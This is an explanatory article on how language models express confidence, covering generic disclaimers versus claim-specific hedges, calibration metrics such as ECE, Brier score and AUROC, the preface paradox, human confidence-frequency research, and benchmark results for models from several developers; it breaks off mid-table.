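# Generic humility with specific overconfidence in language model answers

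## What the pattern is and how confidence is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of what they write is false. Developers warn of this in general terms, and the models sometimes add their own warning. The specific claims in an answer, including the false ones, may still come without any sign of doubt. Generic humility with specific overconfidence means expressing caution about an answer as a whole but more certainty about individual claims than their accuracy warrants.

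Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the obelisk in St Peter's Square in Rome and gets this (invented) answer:

> The obelisk came to Rome from Egypt in the reign of the emperor Caligula. It is a single piece of red granite and has no hieroglyphs. Domenico Fontana moved it to its present position in 1590, on the orders of Pope Sixtus V. I can make mistakes, so please check anything important.

Everything here is right except the year. Fontana, an architect, moved the obelisk in 1586. The closing sentence is also true, but it doesn't help the reader find the error. A reader who takes it seriously has to check every claim in the answer, and one without time for that will probably check none.

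### Four ways of expressing doubt

The most familiar warning is the one in the interface, written by the company rather than the model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the line under ChatGPT's text box, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Google's Gemini has a similar one. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a collection of design examples, presents that disclaimer as a way to make clear how well a system works, but adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users. The companies' help pages are more direct. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the model may express high confidence in incorrect answers, and Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* warns that Claude can write things that look correct but are very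 mistaken. The developers therefore describe the overconfidence openly, but in general warnings that stay the same whatever the user asks.

A generic disclaimer in the answer has much the same content, but the model writes it, as in the last sentence about the obelisk. It applies to the model or the whole answer and doesn't identify any particular claim as doubtful.

A claim-specific hedge marks one claim. "Fontana moved it, probably in 1590" would still give the wrong year, but the reader would know to check it. OpenAI (2025) asks for this form by default in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It recommends conversational wording ("I think", "It might be") and, for figures the model is unsure of, round numbers or ranges. In an example about large animals lost in the last ice age, it accepts "over 100 species" and rejects "127". When the model is uncertain about a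 large part of a response, the qualifier may go beside that part or at the end. Position therefore does not decide whether a warning is generic, and "I am not sure of the year" is claim-specific even as the last line of the answer.

OpenAI ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A model that put "probably" in front of every claim would rank lower on each claim it had right, and readers could no longer use its hedges to tell which claims were doubtful.

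The last form is a number the model gives when asked. If a user asks how sure it is of the year, the model might reply "60%". This is its item-level confidence, the probability it states that one particular answer or claim is correct. OpenAI tells its models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them, so the numbers researchers study mostly come from prompts that ordinary users seldom write. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says the model should not convey more or less confidence than it has, a standard that applies to both words and numbers.

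The pattern combines general humility about a model's answers with overconfidence in specific claims, and evidence of one does not establish the other. The humility appears as a disclaimer or as a modest overall estimate, which is the number a model gives when a researcher asks what share of a set of answers it will get right. Researchers can detect the overconfidence only by comparing the model's confidence in many claims with how many of them are true.

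The obelisk answer alone establishes very little. The model may attach the same disclaimer to every answer, including sums it never gets wrong. The false date is also weak evidence, because a well-calibrated model that is 90% sure of each claim will still get about one in ten wrong. An interface warning is even weaker evidence, because it shows the company's caution rather than anything the model produced.

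### Scoring ten answers

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are correct. Among all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80%, four in five are right. Nobody can check this on a single answer, so every measure needs a set. Take ten short factual questions, with a percentage from the model for each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
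|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +15 points |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 25% | +55 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, when the result is positive. Write *c* for the confidence in an answer, *y* for the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) and *N* for the number of answers:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

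The model's confidence averages 76% across the ten answers, and five are right, so it is overconfident by 26 percentage points. Michael and colleagues took this measure from psychology. Across the eleven models they tested, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. In the table, the two answers at 40% were underconfident, and they pulled the total down. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, taking the size of the gap in each bin without its sign, and weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

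$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers in bin *b*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. The sum is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. With one bin for each row of the table, it is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.30.

ECE has two weaknesses. It ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same score. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence as well. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Putting all ten answers into a single bin lowers the ECE from 0.30 to 0.26, although no answer has changed. Ten bins of equal width are a common choice, and Michael and colleagues add an eleventh to separate out answers given with exactly 100% confidence.

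The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence gets a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong one gets (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The penalties add up to 0.84 for the four answers at 90%, 1.96 for the four at 80% and 0.52 for the two at 40%. The total is 3.32, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.33.

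A user deciding which claims to check needs a confidence signal with good discrimination, meaning that it separates correct answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. Someone draws one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. At 0.5, confidence is no better than a coin flip for telling right answers from wrong ones, and at 1, every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

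Five of the ten answers are right and five are wrong, which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 pairs, the wrong answer does in 5, and the two tie in 7. Counting a tie as half a win gives 16.5 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.66.

Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. Keep the same ten answers and replace the confidences, once with a flat 50% for everything and once with 95% for each right answer and 85% for each wrong one:

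| Measure | Model's own figures | 50% for every answer | 95% if right, 85% if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.26 | 0 | 0.40 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.5 | 1 |

The flat 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding an error. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has an ECE of zero, even though it gives right and wrong answers identical scores. A generic disclaimer doesn't distinguish them either. Even if it gave an accurate error rate ("about half of my answers are wrong"), it would apply equally to every claim, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

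The 95/85 figures are badly overconfident, but they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A user who learned to distrust anything below 90% would catch every mistake. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so, as Sarfati and colleagues note, rescaling them without changing the order does not change AUROC. Overconfidence is therefore fairly easy to correct by rescaling when a signal discriminates well, but rescaling cannot help a signal that discriminates badly, because the information about which answer is wrong is missing.

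*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of how inflated confidence arises inside models, favours the Brier score as the more complete measure because it penalises both miscalibration and poor discrimination. This makes it a fair overall grade, but it doesn't show which of the two problems a model has. In the table, the uninformative 50% gets a better Brier score than the figures that pick out every error. Neither a Brier score nor an ECE is enough on its own to show overconfidence.

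Real models usually fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, show results for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions: an AUROC of 0.778, with confidence above accuracy. The model's confidence did carry information about which answers were wrong, at too high a level. (Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to measure a model.)

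### Where a confidence figure comes from

The calculations above took the model's percentages as given. Researchers get confidence figures from three sources, which can give different figures for the same answer.

One source of confidence scores is token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D and take the highest as the confidence. For free text, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean over the tokens of the answer, so that two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This average reflects the phrasing as well as the fact. If a model could equally well write "moved it in" or "re-erected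 it in" before a year, the average drops for reasons unrelated to the year. Another method is to show the model its finished answer and compare the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". All of these methods need access to the probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Repeated sampling requires only the model's answers. The researcher asks the same question several times and takes the share of samples that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. If the model answers 1586 six times in ten and 1590 four times, its confidence in 1586 is 60%. This takes several times as much computing as asking once, and it measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times scores 100%.

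The last source is the model's own words, either a percentage or a hedge. Researchers have to convert a hedge to a number before scoring it, and people disagree on the number. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten English-speaking annotators for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 hedged answers conveyed. The average range was about 23 percentage points wide, so the researchers represent each hedge as a spread of probabilities instead of a single value. A flat statement such as "in 1590" raises a similar difficulty, because treating it as a claim of 100% certainty is the researcher's assumption.

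Terranova and colleagues also compared all three sources, on 23 versions of openly available models and 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. The models favoured multiples of five, and some of the percentages they stated for four-option questions were below 25%, which is too low because a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Asking for a hedge worsened the calibration of the letter probabilities, whose ECE was 0.11 when the model gave only a letter and 0.28 when it also had to express its confidence in words.

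The ranking is less general than it looks. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and when the researchers removed the answer options in a smaller check, hedges did better than average token probability (an ECE of 0.49 against 0.54, both poor). It is safer to conclude that the sources disagree and that a figure from one cannot substitute for a figure from another. Users see only the words, so the overconfidence in this pattern has to be measured from the words. The other two sources can show whether a model had usable information about its own errors that its wording left out.

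Preference training, a late stage of development, strongly influences that wording. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as adjusting a model towards responses that people, or other models used in their place, rate as better. Developers often first train a reward model on those ratings, then use it to score the language model's responses during training. Reward models tend to favour confident wording.

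## When general humility and confident claims are consistent

Admitting to making mistakes is usually consistent with sounding sure of every claim. The combination can seem insincere, because an honest admission seems to call for less confidence in some of the claims. A puzzle about book prefaces shows why it usually doesn't.

### The preface paradox

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, took an example from a mathematics textbook by Raymond Wilder. Wilder thanked colleagues in the preface and added that they were not to blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein". An author like this believes each statement in the book, or would have taken it out. The same author may have published before and received corrections from readers, which is good evidence that the new book has errors too. Both attitudes look sensible. (Wilder's modesty was justified. According to the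 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, a 1982 reprint has three pages of errata.)

Write the statements in the book as *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. The preface adds the belief that they are not all true:

$$\neg(s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge \dots \wedge s_n)$$

The author can see that these *n* + 1 beliefs cannot all be true, and philosophers usually regard knowingly holding incompatible beliefs as irrational. But dropping the preface remark would mean believing that the book has no errors, and the author has no reason to withdraw any particular statement.

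Makinson's tentative answer was that each belief is rational but the whole set is not. This implied that the sensible author would have to change some beliefs to have a rational set, a consequence Makinson called perhaps unwelcome. Almost fifty years later, Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, accepted that an inconsistent set can be rational and looked for criteria for when someone may reasonably keep one.

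Many philosophers reject the principle of agglomeration, which says that anyone who rationally believes *p* and rationally believes *q* also rationally believes *p and q*. Henry Kyburg rejected it in 1961 because of lotteries. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99% chance of losing. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99% likely will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one will win. Without agglomeration, these beliefs don't combine into belief in a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that philosophers often argue by showing that a few plausible claims cannot all be true, and such arguments have little force if inconsistent beliefs are acceptable. Kyburg might answer that inconsistency is tolerable across a whole book but not among four sentences.

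Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, denies that the preface writer's beliefs conflict. Clarke imagines a historian, Jennifer, who has just finished a series of lectures. A Professor Socrates accuses her of arrogance because, by making a great many claims, she has in effect claimed to have made no errors. The accusation is absurd, and Clarke takes this as a sign that confidence in each claim does not commit Jennifer to claiming that the whole series is free of errors. Clarke's explanation is that the context changes between the body of a book and its preface, so the preface does not contradict the body.

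Clarke also describes a game, due to the philosopher Richard Foley, in which knowingly accepting an error is the best policy. Nine of ten cups hide a pea, and a player wins a dollar for each correct guess and loses a dollar for each wrong one. Guessing "pea" for every cup guarantees one error and earns $8. A player who tries for a perfect score has to guess at random which cup is empty. This earns $10 one time in ten, but otherwise it produces two errors and earns $6, for an average of $6.40.

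The most useful reply for measuring confidence treats belief as a matter of degree. Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* discusses Foley's proposal that believing a claim is rational when a sufficiently high confidence in it is rational, usually something short of certainty. The author can then believe every sentence and still expect an error, because small doubts accumulate. In Silva's example, twelve independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, have only a 28% chance of all being true. Some philosophers reject the proposal because being 99% sure that a lottery ticket will lose, based on the odds alone, does not seem enough for believing that it will. Their objection is about what counts as belief and does not change the arithmetic of confidence.

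### What adds up and what does not

Suppose an answer contains twenty claims and the speaker is 95% confident of each. If the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

"I may be wrong somewhere" therefore understates the risk, since an error is more likely than not. The risk depends heavily on the answer's length. If each claim is still 95% likely to be correct, five claims have a 23% chance of containing an error, and a hundred have a 99% chance. So a general warning can be appropriate in a long answer even if confidence in each claim is justified.

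The warning conflicts with the speaker's confidence only if the speaker is certain of every claim. If the speaker gives all twenty claims 100%, the chance of an error is zero and there is nothing to warn about. At 99% each, the chance of at least one error is already 18%. A generic disclaimer is therefore compatible with almost any level of confidence in the individual claims, and finding one alongside confident claims is not evidence of a fault.

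An overall estimate is much easier to contradict, because it is a number. Each claim contributes either 1 or 0 to the count of correct claims, so on average it contributes its own probability of being correct. The expected number correct is the sum of these probabilities:

$$E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i = 20 \times 0.95 = 19$$

This sum rule doesn't need the claims to be independent. If all twenty come from one document that may be a forgery, they could be true or false together. At the other extreme, the speaker might know that exactly one is false and have no idea which, as in a game with twenty cups and nineteen peas. Confidence in each claim is 95% in both cases:

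| How the errors are related | Chance of at least one error | Expected number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 19 |
| All claims true or all false | 5% | 19 |
| Exactly one claim false | 100% | 19 |

A speaker who is 95% sure of each claim and expects 15 of the twenty to be correct has therefore contradicted themselves, no matter how the errors are related. The contradiction remains if 15 was meant as a median, the number that the true count is as likely to fall below as above. If there were an even chance of 15 or fewer, the expected number could be at most 17.5, halfway between 15 and 20, which is still less than the 19 implied by 95% confidence in each claim.

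The overall-item gap measures the contradiction as mean item-level confidence minus the overall estimate, both in percentages. Here it is 95% minus 75%, or 20 percentage points. It is positive because the speaker is humbler about the set than about the individual items.

### The same gap in people

Psychologists found this gap in people long before anyone could look for it in language models. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 350 two-option questions. Fifty were general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The other 300 asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, and covered every pairing of 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 with over 100,000 people. After each answer, the students gave their confidence, from 50% for a guess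 to 100% for certainty. After every fifty answers, they estimated how many of those fifty they had got right.

On general knowledge questions, participants' confidence in their answers averaged 66.7%, but they got 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by about 14 points. Yet their estimates of how many they had right were too low by only about one answer in fifty. On questions about cities, their confidence averaged 70.8%, close to the 71.7% they got right, but their estimates were too low by about nine answers in fifty. Gigerenzer and colleagues called this difference between confidence in individual answers and estimates of the number right the confidence-frequency effect.

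They repeated the experiment with 97 other students, some of whom again made an estimate after every fifty answers. Other researchers have found the gap too. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) credit the first report to May, who tested students on psychology in the 1980s. In *The confidence-frequency effect*, Fleisig and Zakay (2014) found it among 40 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. All figures in the table are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points. The overall estimates for the first experiment are calculated from the average shortfalls.

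| Test | Mean confidence | Overall estimate | Share right | Overall-item gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, general knowledge | 66.7 | 50.6 | 52.9 | 16.1 |
| First experiment, cities | 70.8 | 53.2 | 71.7 | 17.6 |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 71.0 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 19.0 |
| Second experiment, cities | 79.2 | 63.5 | 74.5 | 15.7 |
| May, psychology | 81 | 63 | 72 | 18 |
| Fleisig and Zakay, general knowledge | 76.9 | 57.3 | 70.9 | 19.6 |

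The gap is between 15 and 20 points in every row. The overall estimate is also too low in every row, sometimes by more than the confidence is too high, so a modest overall estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the gap by reference classes, the sets of cases people have in mind when they judge how likely something is. To judge which of two German cities is larger, a student might recall which one has a football club in the top division. Among pairs of large West German cities where only one had such a club, that city was larger 91% of the time, so a student relying on this cue should be about 91% confident. The reference class here is German cities, but when estimating a score out of fifty, the student thinks of how similar tests went.

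Test writers like tricky questions. They ask whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is, but almost everyone gets it wrong) and leave out easier pairs such as Berlin and Rome. Cues that work well for cities in general then fail unusually often, so students are too confident in each answer. They estimate their total score from earlier tests, so that estimate already allows for tricky questions. When researchers choose cities at random, the cues work as well as usual and confidence in each answer is about right, but students still allow for tricky questions and estimate too low a score. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes serves an untypical bottle. The taster can be fairly sure of the region each time and still expect a lower success rate over the whole evening.

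In the second experiment the researchers explicitly asked students for well-calibrated percentages, but the gap remained. At the end, 67 of the 97 students estimated that some of their "100% confident" answers were wrong. Most explained in interviews that they had been certain of each answer but knew that some would be wrong, without knowing which. They were in almost the same position as Makinson's author, but their expectation of mistakes was inconsistent with their stated confidence, because 100% leaves no room for error. An author who is 95% sure of each statement can consistently expect some mistakes.

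Gigerenzer and colleagues dispute that such a mismatch is an error. For a frequentist, a probability describes how often something happens in a class of cases, so a single answer has no probability that a success rate could contradict. Brenner and colleagues reply that experimenters tell people what the scale means, and that people use such numbers to inform one another. A client whose lawyer is 99% sure of winning has reason to be upset to learn that the lawyer's 99% forecasts come true 75% of the time. That reply is convincing for any percentage meant to guide someone else's decision, including one from a chatbot.

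### Disputed causes

Brenner and colleagues accept that the gap exists but reject trick questions as the explanation for overconfidence. If trick questions were the cause, choosing questions at random would remove the overconfidence, but it persists when the questions are hard. In one study they cite, Griffin and Tversky picked pairs of American states at random and asked which had the larger population. People were 75% confident on average and 68% right. Brenner and colleagues also cite a summary of about 25 data sets, all with randomly chosen questions. Confidence exceeded accuracy in all five sets where people got no more than 65% right, and fell below it in all four where they got more than 78% right. They conclude that overconfidence depends mainly on difficulty. The good match on German cities may therefore be partly due to the questions being of middling difficulty. Gigerenzer and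 colleagues picked out fifty city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones and found similar overconfidence. That result fits both accounts, because the fifty questions were harder than the full set and were no longer a random sample.

Difficulty may explain why people are too confident in single answers, but it doesn't explain why the same people give a lower estimate for the whole set. Griffin and Tversky argue that the two judgements use different evidence. Confidence in one answer reflects the arguments for and against it, while an expected score reflects how hard the task seems and how similar tasks have gone. This is close to the idea of two reference classes, but Griffin and Tversky don't claim that either judgement is well calibrated.

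Brenner and colleagues tested whether people answer confidence and frequency questions differently when the evidence is the same. They gave 39 students short personality profiles, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and asked them to predict answers to 78 questions, including whether the person enjoyed gambling. Half the students gave their confidence in predictions about one individual. The rest estimated what percentage of people with that profile would give the predicted answer. The two groups gave practically the same figures, averaging 72.1% when only 59.6% of the predictions were right, so asking for a frequency does not in itself make people modest. But no student estimated how many of their own predictions were correct, so the experiment doesn't disprove the gap in self-estimates.

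A simpler explanation is that people misjudge how many of their guesses are right. On a question with two options, a blind guess is right half the time, so someone who guesses ten answers should count about five of them as correct. Fleisig and Zakay describe an experiment by Liberman in which some participants estimated their percentage correct, while others first heard that guessing alone would get about 50%. The first group's estimates were below their average confidence, and the second group's were above it. Since one sentence of instruction could reverse the gap, misjudged guesses probably explain much of it.

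Fleisig and Zakay propose that people miscount their correct answers by adding the answers they were sure of to about half of their guesses and ignoring the rest. If someone answers ten questions, three with 100% confidence, four with 50% and three with 70%, this shortcut gives 3 + 2 = 5 correct, while the sum rule gives 3 + 2 + 2.1 = 7.1. Poor memory doesn't seem to be the cause, since the students could later recall fairly accurately how often they had used each level of confidence. Their recollections implied an average confidence of about 76% or 77%, and the true average was 76.9%.

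Fleisig and Zakay also report a study by Griffin and Buehler that is hard to reconcile with the reference-class explanation. Participants explained in writing how they had estimated their scores. The gap was largest among those who counted only the answers they were certain of. It was smallest among those who considered the difficulty of the test and their experience with similar ones, which is the kind of thinking that Gigerenzer and colleagues say produces the gap. Written explanations are an imperfect record of how people reach a judgement, but these fit miscounting better.

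Both explanations fit another result from the second Konstanz experiment. Some students estimated their score after every two answers instead of every fifty, and their gap was much smaller, at 6.9 points on general knowledge and 3.3 on cities. With only two answers, people can easily remember how sure they were of each, and there is little to count. Outside information also affects overall estimates. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* (2025), people rated their own performance higher when positive feedback was more frequent and lower when negative feedback was more frequent, although their accuracy stayed the same.

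The effect is not universal. Fleisig and Zakay report that Keren found no gap after excluding estimates below chance, though other experiments did not support this guessing explanation. Schneider (1995), in *Item Difficulty, Discrimination, and the Confidence-Frequency Effect in a Categorical Judgment Task*, asked people to judge whether a man or a woman had written a sample of handwriting, and found only slight overconfidence in single judgements and slight underestimation of the number correct. The size of the gap depends on the task. The guessing explanation may not apply to open questions such as the year Fontana moved the obelisk, where a blind guess is nearly always wrong and leaving guesses out of the count makes little difference.

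### When the combination is a fault

If a model gives both a confidence for each answer and an estimate of how many answers are correct, the confidences should sum to the estimate. If the confidences for twenty answers sum to 19 and the overall estimate is 15, the two figures cannot both be right, and this is clear before anyone checks an answer. Checking the answers then shows where the error lies. If 15 are correct, the model was overconfident about single answers. If 19 are correct, its overall estimate was too low. If 17 are correct, the individual confidences were too high and the overall estimate was too low. Consistent figures can still be inaccurate. A model that gives 95% confidence to each of twenty answers and estimates that 19 are correct is consistent, but it is badly overconfident if only 12 are. The comparison is valid only if both figures refer to the same answers, because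 an estimate for "questions like these" may rest on a harder set.

A generic disclaimer contains no number, so the sum rule can almost never show that it is inconsistent with the specific claims. The objection to it has to be that it leaves out something the speaker knows. If a speaker really is 95% sure of each of twenty claims, a general warning is honest because the speaker has nothing more specific to offer. But suppose the speaker is 99% sure of sixteen claims and 79% sure of the other four. The expected number correct is still 19 (15.84 + 3.16), and the same warning is just as true. However, the four doubtful claims account for 0.84 of the one expected error. A reader who knew which four they were could check a fifth of the answer and expect to find 84% of the errors.

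## How sure models say they are of single answers

Language models often state more confidence in single answers than their accuracy justifies. The excess is largest on hard questions. Many models are underconfident on easy questions, and on some tests a recent model's average confidence is about right or too low.

### Eleven models, six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%, but the results behind these averages varied widely. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were ordinary chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The figures below are averages over all eleven, calculated from the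 results for each model.

| Question set | Task | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 69% | 52% | +17 points |
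| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 points |

(Weighted by the number of questions, these results average about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap is the same nine points.)

On the two easiest sets, ten of the eleven models were underconfident. The other, the smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters, was overconfident by two or three points on each.

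The models fell into two groups on the logic puzzles. Four got at least 95% right, and o3 was underconfident by 15 points. The other seven got between 29% and 45% right, though their average confidence was between 64% and 90%. GPT-4o, for example, got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%. Every model was given the same puzzles, so how hard a question is depends on the model.

For HaluEval, the researchers supplied each answer instead of having the model produce it, told the model that the answer was its own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About half the supplied answers were deliberately false, so the 52% reflects the design of the test, not the models' accuracy. o3's confidence averaged 54%, close to the share of answers that were correct. Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 96%, so its confidence in the false answers must have averaged at least 91%.

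### LifeEval

These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each prompt describes a person by sex and an age already reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, depending on the question.

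US life tables give the true probability. For a guess *k* and a distance *r*, it is the sum of the chances of dying at each age in the window:

$$p(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} P(\text{death at age } i \mid \text{sex, age already reached})$$

The researchers can therefore compare stated confidence with a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. They can also calculate the best possible guess for each question, and they define difficulty as 1 minus that guess's probability of success. On average, the best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time, and the models' guesses 53.4%. The models guessed nearly as well as they could, so the main problem was their stated confidence.

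When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Within twenty years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but not by enough. Most of the problem was in the chat models:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
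| Mean true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Increase in overconfidence with difficulty (slope) | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidence figures that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The slope is about 0 if a model's confidence falls in step with its chance of being right, and about 1 if its confidence stays the same however hard the question is. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was about the same whether the answer had to be right to within one year or twenty. Its average confidence was 80%.

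Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the responses for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about half of o3's responses and over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But memorisation doesn't explain the whole difference. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.04 and a slope of 0.18, and only one of its 751 responses showed strong evidence of memorisation. Models also still tended to be overconfident on hard questions when the researchers kept only the responses with no sign of memorised figures.

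### Why noise can produce the hard-easy effect

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Brenner and colleagues described it in people, who were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. Part of the effect can arise without any bias towards confidence, because a speaker can't judge perfectly how hard each question is.

Suppose half the questions a model receives are easy for it, and it gets 90% of them right. The other half are hard, and it gets 50% right. It recognises which kind it has three times out of four. Among the questions that look easy, three quarters really are easy, so the model will get

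$$0.75 \times 90\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 80\%$$

of them right. By the same calculation, it will get 60% right among those that look hard. If it states 80% and 60%, it is perfectly calibrated.

A researcher who sorts the questions by their real difficulty will still find a hard-easy effect. The model states 80% confidence on three-quarters of the easy questions and 60% on the rest, an average of 75%, but it gets 90% of them right. On the hard questions, its confidence averages 65%, but it gets 50% right. It looks underconfident by 15 points on easy questions and overconfident by 15 on hard ones, even though its confidence figures are the best it could give with the information it has.

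Overconfidence on a difficult test is weak evidence of a general bias. Benchmark designers usually want difficult questions, and even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident if tested only on the harder half of a question set. Michael and colleagues accept that the difficulty of their questions explains part of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. They add that a model may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

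But imperfect recognition of difficulty is a poor explanation for overconfidence in LifeEval, where the prompt states how close the guess has to be, such as within one year or within twenty. A model that is 34% confident when its chance of being right is 10% is bad at turning an obvious difficulty into a number.

### Newer models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests somewhat newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers wrote 200 four-option multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations, and the answers to a third group are particular words in well-known books. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour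 of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models, counting the same model at different levels of reasoning effort separately, answered every question three times and stated their confidence as a percentage each time.

The main measure is the Brier score. Blind guessing with a stated confidence of 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Refusals count as guesses at 25%, so a model can't improve its score by refusing difficult questions. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

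The table below shows a selection from the ranking. The "flat confidence" column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score a model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy *a* as its confidence in every answer. That score is *a*(1 − *a*).

| | Share right | Brier score | Brier score with flat confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
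| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
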